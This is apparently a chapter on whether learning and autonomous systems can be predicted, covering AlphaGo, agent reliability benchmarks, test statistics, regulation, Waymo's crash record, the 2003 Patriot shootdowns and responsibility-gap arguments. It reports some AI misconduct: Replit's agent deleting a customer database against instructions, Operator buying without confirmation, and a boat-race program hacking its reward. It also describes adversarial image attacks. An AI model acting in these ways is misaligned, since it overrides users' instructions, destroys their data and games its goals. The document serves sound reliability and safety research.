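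### Surprising moves and winning results

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A player typically has about 250 moves to choose from each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves, far too many for any computer to check. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself.

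Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, describes move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. AlphaGo played next to one of Lee's stones on the fifth line from the edge, where experts would not normally make this kind of move. Fan Hui, the European champion, who was acting as a judge, at first thought it was a bad move. AlphaGo estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human player would choose it. Later commentators thought the move had won the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

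The one-in-10,000 figure measures only how unusual the move was for a human. Engineers watching the program's calculations could presumably have predicted it shortly before it was played, but the commentators had to rely on their knowledge of how people play Go, which was a poor guide.

The match was also too short to show by itself that AlphaGo's victory was predictable. A player with an even chance of winning each game would win at least four out of five about 19 per cent of the time. Later results were more convincing. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Another version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human examples by playing 4.9 million games against itself, and beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

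Simpson thinks AlphaGo's goal partly explains its strange moves. The program maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one. Human players like to win by a lot and treat a big lead as a sign that they will probably win, so a move that gives up territory to make victory slightly safer can look like a mistake to them. Knowing AlphaGo's goal makes its style easier to understand, but is not enough to predict its next move.

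In 2020, an AI program flying a simulated fighter jet beat a human pilot 5–0. The program often fired while the two aircraft were flying straight at each other. Human pilots try to get behind their opponent instead, because a head-on attack is extremely dangerous and training rules forbid it. It is also very hard, because the pilot has only a split second to shoot and is usually busy trying not to crash.

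Simpson calls this mixture of surprise and success "unpredictable brilliance", but adds that it is unclear how well the simulation predicts real combat. One reason for doubt is that nobody dies in a simulated collision. The program showed that the tactic could win under the simulation's rules, but an air force would also want to know how many aircraft it would lose.

### High scores and failed aims

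AlphaGo's developers wanted it to win at Go, and the rules of Go define winning exactly. In most tasks, developers have to choose a measurable substitute for what they want. Reward hacking occurs when the system finds a way to score highly on that measure without achieving the aim.

In 2016, OpenAI described a program that its researchers had trained to play a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a program that maximised its points would learn to race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average.

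Judged by its score, the boat was as great a success as AlphaGo, and its behaviour was also surprising. Wiener had warned of a military version of the same problem. If the rules for victory in a war game do not match what a country wants, a machine trained on the game might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of the country's survival.

Learned behaviour can also go wrong when the measure of success is sensible. By 2014 researchers had found that they could make an image classifier confidently give the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. To see how this can happen, suppose a very simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "tank" if the total is above zero. Someone who knows the weights can make each pixel one shade lighter or darker, whichever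 raises the total. Each change adds only 0.01, but together they add 100. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 1.

A tester who tries random changes may therefore conclude that the classifier is very stable, while an attacker who knows the weights can fool it whenever they like, and so can predict behaviour that its owner cannot.

More recent evidence comes mainly from AI agents based on language models. In 2025, Replit's AI assistant deleted a customer's working database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their reliability tests could have revealed these weaknesses in advance. This is plausible, but they matched each incident to a suitable test afterwards, without having tested the agents beforehand.

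Rabanser and colleagues tested how agents respond to small, harmless changes in their instructions. For each task, they had a language model write five versions that meant the same thing but contained the abbreviations, typing errors and fragments that real users produce. On customer-service tasks, most of the leading models did almost as well as with the original instructions. On general assistant tasks that required searching the web, several did much worse. Yet the same agents coped well with technical faults, such as connection timeouts, which the researchers introduced at random into a fifth of the agents' calls to their tools. The researchers suggest that a customer-service agent has so few valid actions available that a slight misreading does little harm, whereas on the web it can lead the agent to run a completely different search.

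### Consistency and accuracy

Knowing an agent's average success rate is not enough to predict whether it will succeed twice at the same task. To measure this consistency separately, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

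Where the models allowed it, the researchers turned off the random sampling that normally varies a language model's answers, but the agents' runs still differed. How busy a server is can slightly change the rounding in its arithmetic, so even a frozen model without random sampling may not give the same output twice. Some of the variation may also have come from outside the agent, since web pages change and the airline's customers were simulated.

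If p is the fraction of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is:

C = (2p − 1)²

This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers averaged it over all the tasks.

Suppose that two agents are both 80 per cent accurate. The first always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks and never solves the rest, while the second has an 80 per cent chance of solving any task each time it tries. The first agent's consistency is 1, but the second's, over many runs, is only 0.36. Given five attempts at a task, the second agent will almost certainly solve it at least once, but has only a 33 per cent chance of solving it all five times. The first agent is like the rain-sensitive drone, and the second is like the erratic one.

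All the models Rabanser and colleagues tested had low outcome consistency, and the newest did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent*, a results page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reports that the model was 62.8 per cent accurate on one benchmark, with an overall consistency of 0.61, and 79.5 per cent accurate on the other, with an overall consistency of 0.84. The overall score also includes variation in the agent's actions and in its use of time and money.

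GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 and 0.84 on the two benchmarks for predicting its own success. A forecaster who knew only the model's average success rate and gave it for every task would have scored slightly lower on the first, at 0.77, and the same on the second.

Other models had similar difficulties. If an agent's confidence is informative, a user who accepts only its most confident answers should get a higher success rate. On the customer-service tasks, selecting answers by confidence worked no better than choosing them at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Selecting by confidence worked somewhat better on GAIA.

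*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 review, recommends measuring the whole course of an agent's actions as well as its final result. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the score depends only on whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent could get full marks after changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. Rabanser and colleagues looked for such violations separately, in the full record of each run. Whether variation in the course of actions matters depends on the task. For creative work, they accept that it may be harmless or even desirable, and suggest not measuring it.

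Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a slightly different question, namely whether a model that makes mistakes tends to make the same ones each time. They divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A gun that always hits three metres to the right of its target has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, and its user can correct it by aiming three metres to the left. A gun that hits three metres to the left half the time and three metres to the right the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, and adjusting the aim won't reduce it.

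Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first gun and 1 for the second. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. They usually took at least 30 answers from each model to each question. These models date from 2025 and are now several generations old.

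In every test, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was simply because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others but considerably more incoherent. The study did not establish why. Long reasoning might cause erratic answers, or a model that has lost track of the problem might both reason for longer and answer erratically.

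Telling models to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are generally more reliable than other models.

On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more coherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent, though this trend was noisy. The larger models were not necessarily less predictable overall, because incoherence is the share of error due to variance, and that share can rise even when a model's answers vary less. For example, if error falls from 10 to 4 while variance falls from 4 to 3, the share rises from 40 to 75 per cent.

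When several answers were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to their number, as statistical theory predicts, but bias did not change. Averaging is useful for exam questions, but Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually cannot undo its actions and try again.

They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the persistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But they chose tasks in which the training objective was probably close to what the developers wanted. Where the two differ, as in the boat race, they expect the mismatch to cause most failures as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue its training objective better.

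### Forecasting success instead of each step

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes that people forecast "validity indicators", such as whether an AI system will succeed at a task and whether it will do so safely, instead of trying to foresee everything the system will do. One of its examples is a language model writing a marketing speech. The people who asked for the speech want to know in advance whether it will follow their outline, avoid offending anyone and persuade the audience to buy the product. They don't want to be able to predict every word, because they want the speech to be original.

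The forecast comes from a second model, which may be much simpler than the system itself. Suppose that the makers of a self-driving car have records of many journeys, with a score for how winding each road was and a note of whether the car arrived safely. They could use the records to fit a standard formula for the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bw)))

The variable w is a score for how winding the road is, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the formula to the records. If a is 3 and b is −1, the car has an 88 per cent chance of success on a road with a score of 1 and a 12 per cent chance on a road with a score of 5. The makers could then have the car refuse any journey with a chance of success below some threshold.

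Explainable AI aims to find out why a system made a particular decision, often after something has gone wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is about whether anyone could have known beforehand, for example, that a delivery robot would fail to deliver a parcel. Verification aims to show that a system meets its specification, whereas a forecaster only has to estimate where the system will work and where it will not. An external forecaster can also give its estimate before the system starts, unlike the agents that rated their own finished work in the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

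Yampolskiy's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns particular actions and leaves room for statistical predictions of results. In practice, though, the forecaster also learns from past cases. If all its records come from dry roads, it may give a confident and badly wrong forecast for an icy one. People also have to agree on what counts as success before they can collect the records. This is easy for a car journey and harder for a marketing speech. Some of the paper's examples, such as whether a user will become too dependent on a chatbot, are complicated even to measure.

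### Settings without an agreed way to win

Go has a fixed board, complete rules and an agreed winner, so researchers can call AlphaGo's moves surprising and its results good without arguing about what "good" means. Benchmarks also have a clear definition of success. Each customer-service task on τ-bench has a correct final database, and each question in GAIA has a short correct answer, even though agents can browse the web to find it.

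Opening up the environment alone seems to slow gains in agents' reliability. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which is fully simulated, and barely at all on GAIA, where agents use the web. Rabanser and colleagues think the web's unpredictability may be part of the reason, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

If the goal is open as well, researchers can find out whether a system behaves consistently but not whether it behaves well. Hägele and colleagues asked models questions about AI safety without giving them answers to choose from. They could measure how much the answers varied in meaning, but they could not measure bias in the usual way, because bias is the distance from a correct answer and these questions had no agreed one.

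The same problem would affect a forecast of a weapon's success. Suppose a weapon has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the radars in a valley. One commander may regard destroying them as success, while another may also need the road through the valley to stay open so that refugees can leave. The second commander cannot work out from that figure how likely the road is to stay open, and a record of past missions will not help if nobody wrote down what happened to the road. Simpson makes a similar point about AlphaGo, which was not designed to maximise its margin of victory. This was a minor design decision in Go, but the choice of what to maximise can have serious consequences in an unbounded setting.

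Wiener thought the problem was worst for nuclear war. A machine could not learn to fight one from experience, because enough experience to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. Weapons would also change so quickly that any experience would soon be out of date. The machine would have to learn from war games instead, and someone would have to write the rules for winning them.

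## What testing and systems in use show

Testers can try only a sample of the inputs a learning system may receive, and they use the results to estimate how often it will fail. The less the test resembles later use, the less reliable the estimate is.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose that a machine has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and that the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect another. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is:

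P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

A machine that fails once in a thousand trials on average has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and a worse machine has an even smaller chance. If a machine does complete them, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand trials. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of about:

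3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and the 20 appears because 5 per cent is one in 20.

The 95 per cent is the chance that the test catches a machine that fails, on average, once in a thousand trials, not the chance that a machine that passes is more reliable than that. If a hundred manufacturers each submitted a machine with that failure rate, about five of the machines would get through 3,000 trials without a failure. A manufacturer who kept repeating the test and reported only the clean run could get a much worse machine through. Testers who see one failure and report it have to raise the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so they need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

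Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. The ICRC reports that European and American aviation standards require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the operating life of all aircraft of a given type. Engineers usually take this to mean less than one failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through flight alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. Regulators therefore also require manufacturers to show that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, which they can do by analysing the design. Knowledge of how the aircraft works thus makes up for having too few observed outcomes, but manufacturers of learning systems have less of this knowledge about their own products.

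### When a test result stops applying

The bound holds only if the system stays the same, the conditions stay the same, and nobody is trying to make the system fail.

A system that learns in use keeps changing, so its past record may not describe the current version. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 deliveries a day and retrains itself every night on what it has seen. After 30 days without a failure it has completed 3,000 deliveries, but today's version has made at most 100 of them. That supports a failure rate below 3 per cent, whereas 3,000 deliveries by a single version would support one below 0.1 per cent. The earlier deliveries are still evidence about today's version if each night's training changes the robot's behaviour only slightly, but somebody has to establish that separately. A change that makes no difference to ordinary deliveries may alter how the robot responds to a rare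 situation it has not yet met. Ordinary software updates raise the same difficulty, but developers decide when to release them and can test each one first.

A new environment can raise a system's failure rate even if the system stays the same, because the overall rate depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose that a drone fails on half its flights in snow and never in other weather. In a town where it snows during one flight in a thousand, the drone fails once in 2,000 flights on average, and has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 flights without a failure. In a town where it snows during one flight in ten, the same drone fails on one flight in 20, which is a hundred times as often.

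Simulations let testers run many more trials, including dangerous ones. But the ICRC points out that the people who build a simulation need to know which situations are critical and how to recreate them. A billion simulated miles without a failure put a very low upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator. Whether that bound holds on real roads depends on the simulator's accuracy, which testers also have to check.

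An enemy can choose conditions that random testing is unlikely to cover. If one image in a million fools a weapon's sensors, a random sample of 3,000 images has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one, but an enemy who finds such an image can use it every time. The ICRC describes researchers who put small stickers on a stop sign and made an image recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. Others made a classifier mistake a 3-D printed turtle for a rifle. These tricks do not always work from a different angle or distance, and one that fools one system may not fool another. Testers can employ their own attackers, but if those attackers find no trick, an enemy with more time still might.

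### How civil regulators respond

Civil regulators seldom rely on test records alone. An industrial robot is easy to predict because it repeats the same movements, but the people around it are not. The American standard that the ICRC described in 2019 requires an emergency stop that overrides all other controls, barriers around the robot, and an automatic stop if anyone enters the enclosed area. "Collaborative" robots, which share a workspace with people, have to slow down when somebody is near and stop when they detect an obstacle. The international standard, ISO 10218, takes the same approach, and its 2025 revision includes detailed requirements for collaborative work. These measures make most of the steps a worker might take harmless, so they do not depend on predicting where the worker will step.

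Aviation relies more on supervision, because nobody can fence off an aircraft in flight. Each pilot must have a quick way to disengage the autopilot, and the autopilot must never put unacceptable loads on the aircraft or cause hazardous deviations from its path. But a sudden return to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know what the aircraft is doing. Fail-safes have a similar limitation, because they need a safe state to fall back on. A factory robot can simply stop, but a car travelling at speed on a busy motorway may cause a crash if it stops, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

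In a paper on its approach to AI, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests that aviation regulators from Asia and the Pacific ask applicants where the system is meant to operate, what it should not be used for, and whether the test evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions. Applicants should also explain how they will detect worsening performance after the system enters service, including when its input data drift away from the training data. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

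The detailed European rules are still proposals. A draft from November 2025 deals with AI that assists people or works alongside them. Unmanned Airspace reports that the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that addresses reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present.

The European approach mostly excludes in-service learning. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered models that developers freeze before approval. The 2026 paper offers no separate route for models that keep learning. It calls for configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use, and this would be hard with a model that changed on every flight.

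The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows more change. Under a 2022 law, it can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, and it issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner and release the new version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old one without raising more false alarms. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make these changes without a new application each time.

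In effect, the FDA approves both the first version and a procedure for producing and testing new ones. Each new version has to pass its own test, so the old test result does not have to cover it. The plan therefore depends on how good that test is. If a company tried version after version on the same scans, it would eventually find one that passed by luck.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Its analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The count includes crashes that were other people's fault.

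Waymo has an interest in this result, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes its own independent study in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's total includes the same miles, so the study is more a check on Waymo's method than a second sample. The IIHS researchers also had to judge case by case which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, because companies report even minor scrapes.

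The comparison has other weaknesses. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a careful driver. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed tend to be less severe. Waymo adjusts its figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also combines miles driven by many versions of its software, so the total does not describe the current version alone.

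Even so, these weaknesses cannot easily explain a gap of 82 per cent. The gap was about the same over 271 million miles as over the first 50 million, so someone who had seen only the early figures could have forecast the later total quite well. If the rate stays at 0.67 per million miles, another 100 million miles on similar streets should bring about 67 injury crashes. Allowing only for chance, the number would usually fall between about 50 and 85. Nobody can tell from this forecast which cars will crash or what they will do beforehand.

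The record can establish much less about the worst crashes. Waymo reports no crashes involving serious injury or death in Los Angeles, over 67.1 million miles, or in Atlanta, over 8.6 million. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound for Los Angeles of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. For Atlanta the bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the record there doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo says that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. If human drivers had one fatal crash in every 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without one to show that its cars did better.

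### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. At the time, one of its engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides because its cars had been driving into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and in its report to the federal regulator it described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway rides resumed in July.

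On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. The company said the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

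The 82 per cent figure excludes freeways, so the ban does not contradict it. For the same reason, 271 million miles on city streets could not show that the cars would cope with a freeway closure. The ban also does not show that the cars injure more people on freeways than human drivers do, because the department based its decision on the danger to construction workers, not on a crash rate. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

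Crash statistics are a poor guide to this danger. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) distinguishes a failure, in which a system does not perform as intended, from an accident, in which a failure causes unintended harm to people. The three cars on Route 101 failed without causing an accident, so a table of injury crashes would not show that anything went wrong.

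The total number of crashes on city streets was predictable, but nobody could have said in advance that these three cars would enter this closure on this day. The general kind of failure was easy to foresee by November, because Waymo's engineer had mentioned construction a year earlier and there had been more than a dozen incursions by June. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's view that the new incidents came despite an earlier restriction and attempts to correct the problem. By then the cars were more like the rain-sensitive drone than the erratic one, since they had a known weakness in a recognisable condition. The department responded as that drone's owner would, by keeping the cars away from that condition.

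The incident on Route 101 also shows why a fleet's miles are not fully independent trials. Three copies of one program are much more likely than three human drivers to make the same unusual mistake in the same place, because whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Human drivers are unlikely to repeat the mistake unless something about the place misleads them all. A flaw that every car shares may stay hidden for millions of miles and then appear many times in a week.

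### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

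The British military's inquiry into the first shootdown found several causes. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from the way it was flying. The criteria were very broad, covering many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a limited picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

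The Patriot followed written rules and did not learn. In the Tornado's case it seems to have followed them correctly, since the aircraft met the criteria for a missile. People decided to fire, but they relied on the system's mistaken classification and had little time or information to question it, so their involvement did not make up for the bad rule.

UNIDIR's paper argues that accidents like this are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that what happens in one part directly affects another. Its examples include the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of two space shuttles. The Tornado case fits this description well, because several faults combined within a minute and none of them had to be fatal on its own. But these examples don't show that every such system will have an accident, or how often accidents will happen, and commercial aviation has become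 very safe even though it is also complex.

The Patriot's error rate depends on what it is measured against. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of the eleven targets they are known to have engaged or destroyed were friendly aircraft, which is a high proportion. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down aircraft on two of them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that with so many sorties the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected.

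A peacetime test would probably have missed the problem. If every sortie had carried the same risk of about one in 20,000, an exercise with 3,000 sorties would have had an 86 per cent chance of ending without a shootdown. Its organisers could then have correctly concluded that the rate was probably below one in a thousand, but a rate of one in a thousand would have meant 41 shootdowns in 41,000 sorties.

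Air defence also lacks an obvious fail-safe, because holding fire when a target's identity is uncertain may spare a friendly aircraft or let a missile through.

### The Kargu-2 reports from Libya

The case most often cited as the first autonomous attack on people is much less certain. In March 2021, the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that, in fighting there the year before, combat drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack targets without needing a data link to their operator.

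The panel established that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya, which mattered for the embargo, but not that one had selected and attacked a person without an operator's approval. Because the panel wrote "or", its account does not show which attacks remotely piloted drones carried out. Its remark about data links describes what the weapons could do, and a weapon that can attack without a link can also be used with one. The panel did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed while operating autonomously.

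The report also did not give the number of weapons launched, the number that hit what their users wanted to hit, or the number that hit something else. Even if the attacks were autonomous, the report provides no failure rate and no evidence about whether the users could foresee what the weapons would strike. Wreckage may show which type of drone exploded, but it will not usually show whether somebody approved the target.

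### What accident records leave out

A count of accidents means little without a measure of use. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but the newspaper's analysis found that crashes per million miles were falling. IIHS could calculate a rate only because Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Other robotaxi companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders can't tell whether a company with few crashes has safe cars or rarely uses them.

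Records also depend on who reports incidents. About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, and Waymo has to adjust for this in its analysis. The gaps are likely to be much larger in war. An air force will notice a missing Tornado jet and hold an inquiry, but if a drone destroys a truck carrying farmers instead of soldiers in a remote valley, the army that launched it may record the strike as a success.

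An accident record does not show what the people involved could have foreseen. Two shootdowns look alike in a table, even if one crew ignored a clear warning and the other had none. It took an inquiry to find out what the crew that shot down the Tornado had known. The record also cannot show directly what would have happened without the machine. Waymo can estimate this from millions of human drivers on the same streets, but no similar population of human crews defends the same airspace against the same attacks.

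Most of the autonomous weapons that the ICRC surveyed in 2019 had worked in favourable conditions. Almost all had a human supervisor who could intervene, most could not move around, and armed forces generally switched on their autonomous modes only for limited periods. If such weapons have seldom hit the wrong target, that is evidence that they will seldom do so when used in the same way again, but it is very weak evidence about a drone that searches a town for people.

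## The argument that unpredictable machines leave nobody responsible

After an accident, people usually ask what those involved could have foreseen, because it seems unfair to blame anyone for harm they could not have foreseen. Some philosophers have concluded from this that learning machines will cause harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias first made the argument about learning machines in general in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Sparrow developed a version for weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

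Suppose that an army sends a drone to destroy enemy fuel tankers parked in a valley, and that the drone keeps learning from its own strikes. The enemy hides its tankers under trees, so the drone learns to treat any tanker under a tree as a target. It then destroys a milk tanker parked in the shade of a tree, killing the driver. The army knew that the drone was learning, but nobody knew that it had learned this rule.

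### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible for something only if they have control over it. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual shows who has control. It describes what the machine does in normal use, so users can decide what will happen and accept responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

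No manual can describe behaviour that a machine has yet to learn. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. In outline, the argument is:

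1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict what it will do.
3. The makers and users of a machine that learns in service cannot predict what it will do.
4. Therefore, they are not responsible for what it does.

The premises involve different kinds of predictability. Responsibility for a harm requires control over an outcome, such as the executive's late arrival. Matthias explains control using the operating manual, which makes the machine's behaviour predictable by listing its actions. Much of the evidence for the third premise is about process, namely that neural networks are opaque and that learning in service changes them.

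Matthias therefore needs to show that people who cannot predict the process or the behaviour cannot predict the outcome either. Sometimes they can, as with the delivery robot that arrives by noon whichever route it takes. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might prove mathematically that the lift will eventually minimise the total waiting time. The manufacturer could then predict the outcome for the whole building, though this would not have helped the executive.

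Matthias considers this kind of statistical prediction in a footnote and rejects it. Matthias argues that even if 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best performance, this does not guarantee against errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. But people seldom have such a guarantee about anything. A surgeon who knows that 3 per cent of operations fail cannot tell which ones will, but still controls whether to operate.

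Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth is steering a rover on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common. He thought this unavoidable because useful machines would have to learn in service and make mistakes in order to learn. But an army that chooses a drone that keeps learning could usually have chosen one with a frozen model.

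### Sparrow on programmers, commanders and machines

Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The weapon has reasons for killing them, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and has not mistaken them for anyone else. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for this war crime, and considers three candidates.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever deploys it. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This step of the argument depends on the weapon's behaviour being unpredictable. The tanker drone's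 programmers, for example, wrote its learning procedure but not its rule about trees.

The commanding officer is a more obvious candidate for responsibility. Artillery officers know that some shells will land in the wrong place, and they are responsible for the people those shells kill. Sparrow accepts that this comparison might be close enough if autonomy only meant that a weapon was sometimes unpredictable, and the commander would then be responsible. Unpredictable outcomes alone therefore do not excuse the commander. But Sparrow also claims that a truly autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them.

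Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to distinguish control from predictability. Sending a child assassin may be a more reliable way to kill a particular person than dropping a bomb from a great height. But the child can still choose to do something else, so the commander does not have full control.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself, and Sparrow's reason for ruling it out does not depend on predictability. He argues that nobody can hold a machine responsible unless they can punish it, and that punishment requires it to suffer in a way that people would take seriously. An army could cut a robot's wages or give it electric shocks, but this would not count as punishment unless people could feel sorry for the robot, or feel remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending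 a human soldier.

Unlike Matthias, Sparrow relies on the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that the enemy's lives deserve at least that much respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for occasional accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

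The two arguments lead to different conclusions about the milk tanker. Matthias's argument implies that nobody is responsible, because the drone acted on a rule it had learned in service. Sparrow's argument probably leaves the commander responsible, because the drone had learned a bad way of recognising targets but was still pursuing the aim the army had given it. That makes it more like a stray shell than a child soldier. Sparrow does not say exactly how autonomous a weapon must be before the comparison with artillery fails.

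### Knowingly taking a risk

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, disputes the premise that responsibility requires people to predict a machine's particular actions. Those who deploy an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will do at a given moment, but they know that it is likely to behave in ways they have not foreseen and that in extreme cases it may attack the wrong target. If they use it anyway, they knowingly impose that risk on everyone in the area, whether or not doing so is reckless.

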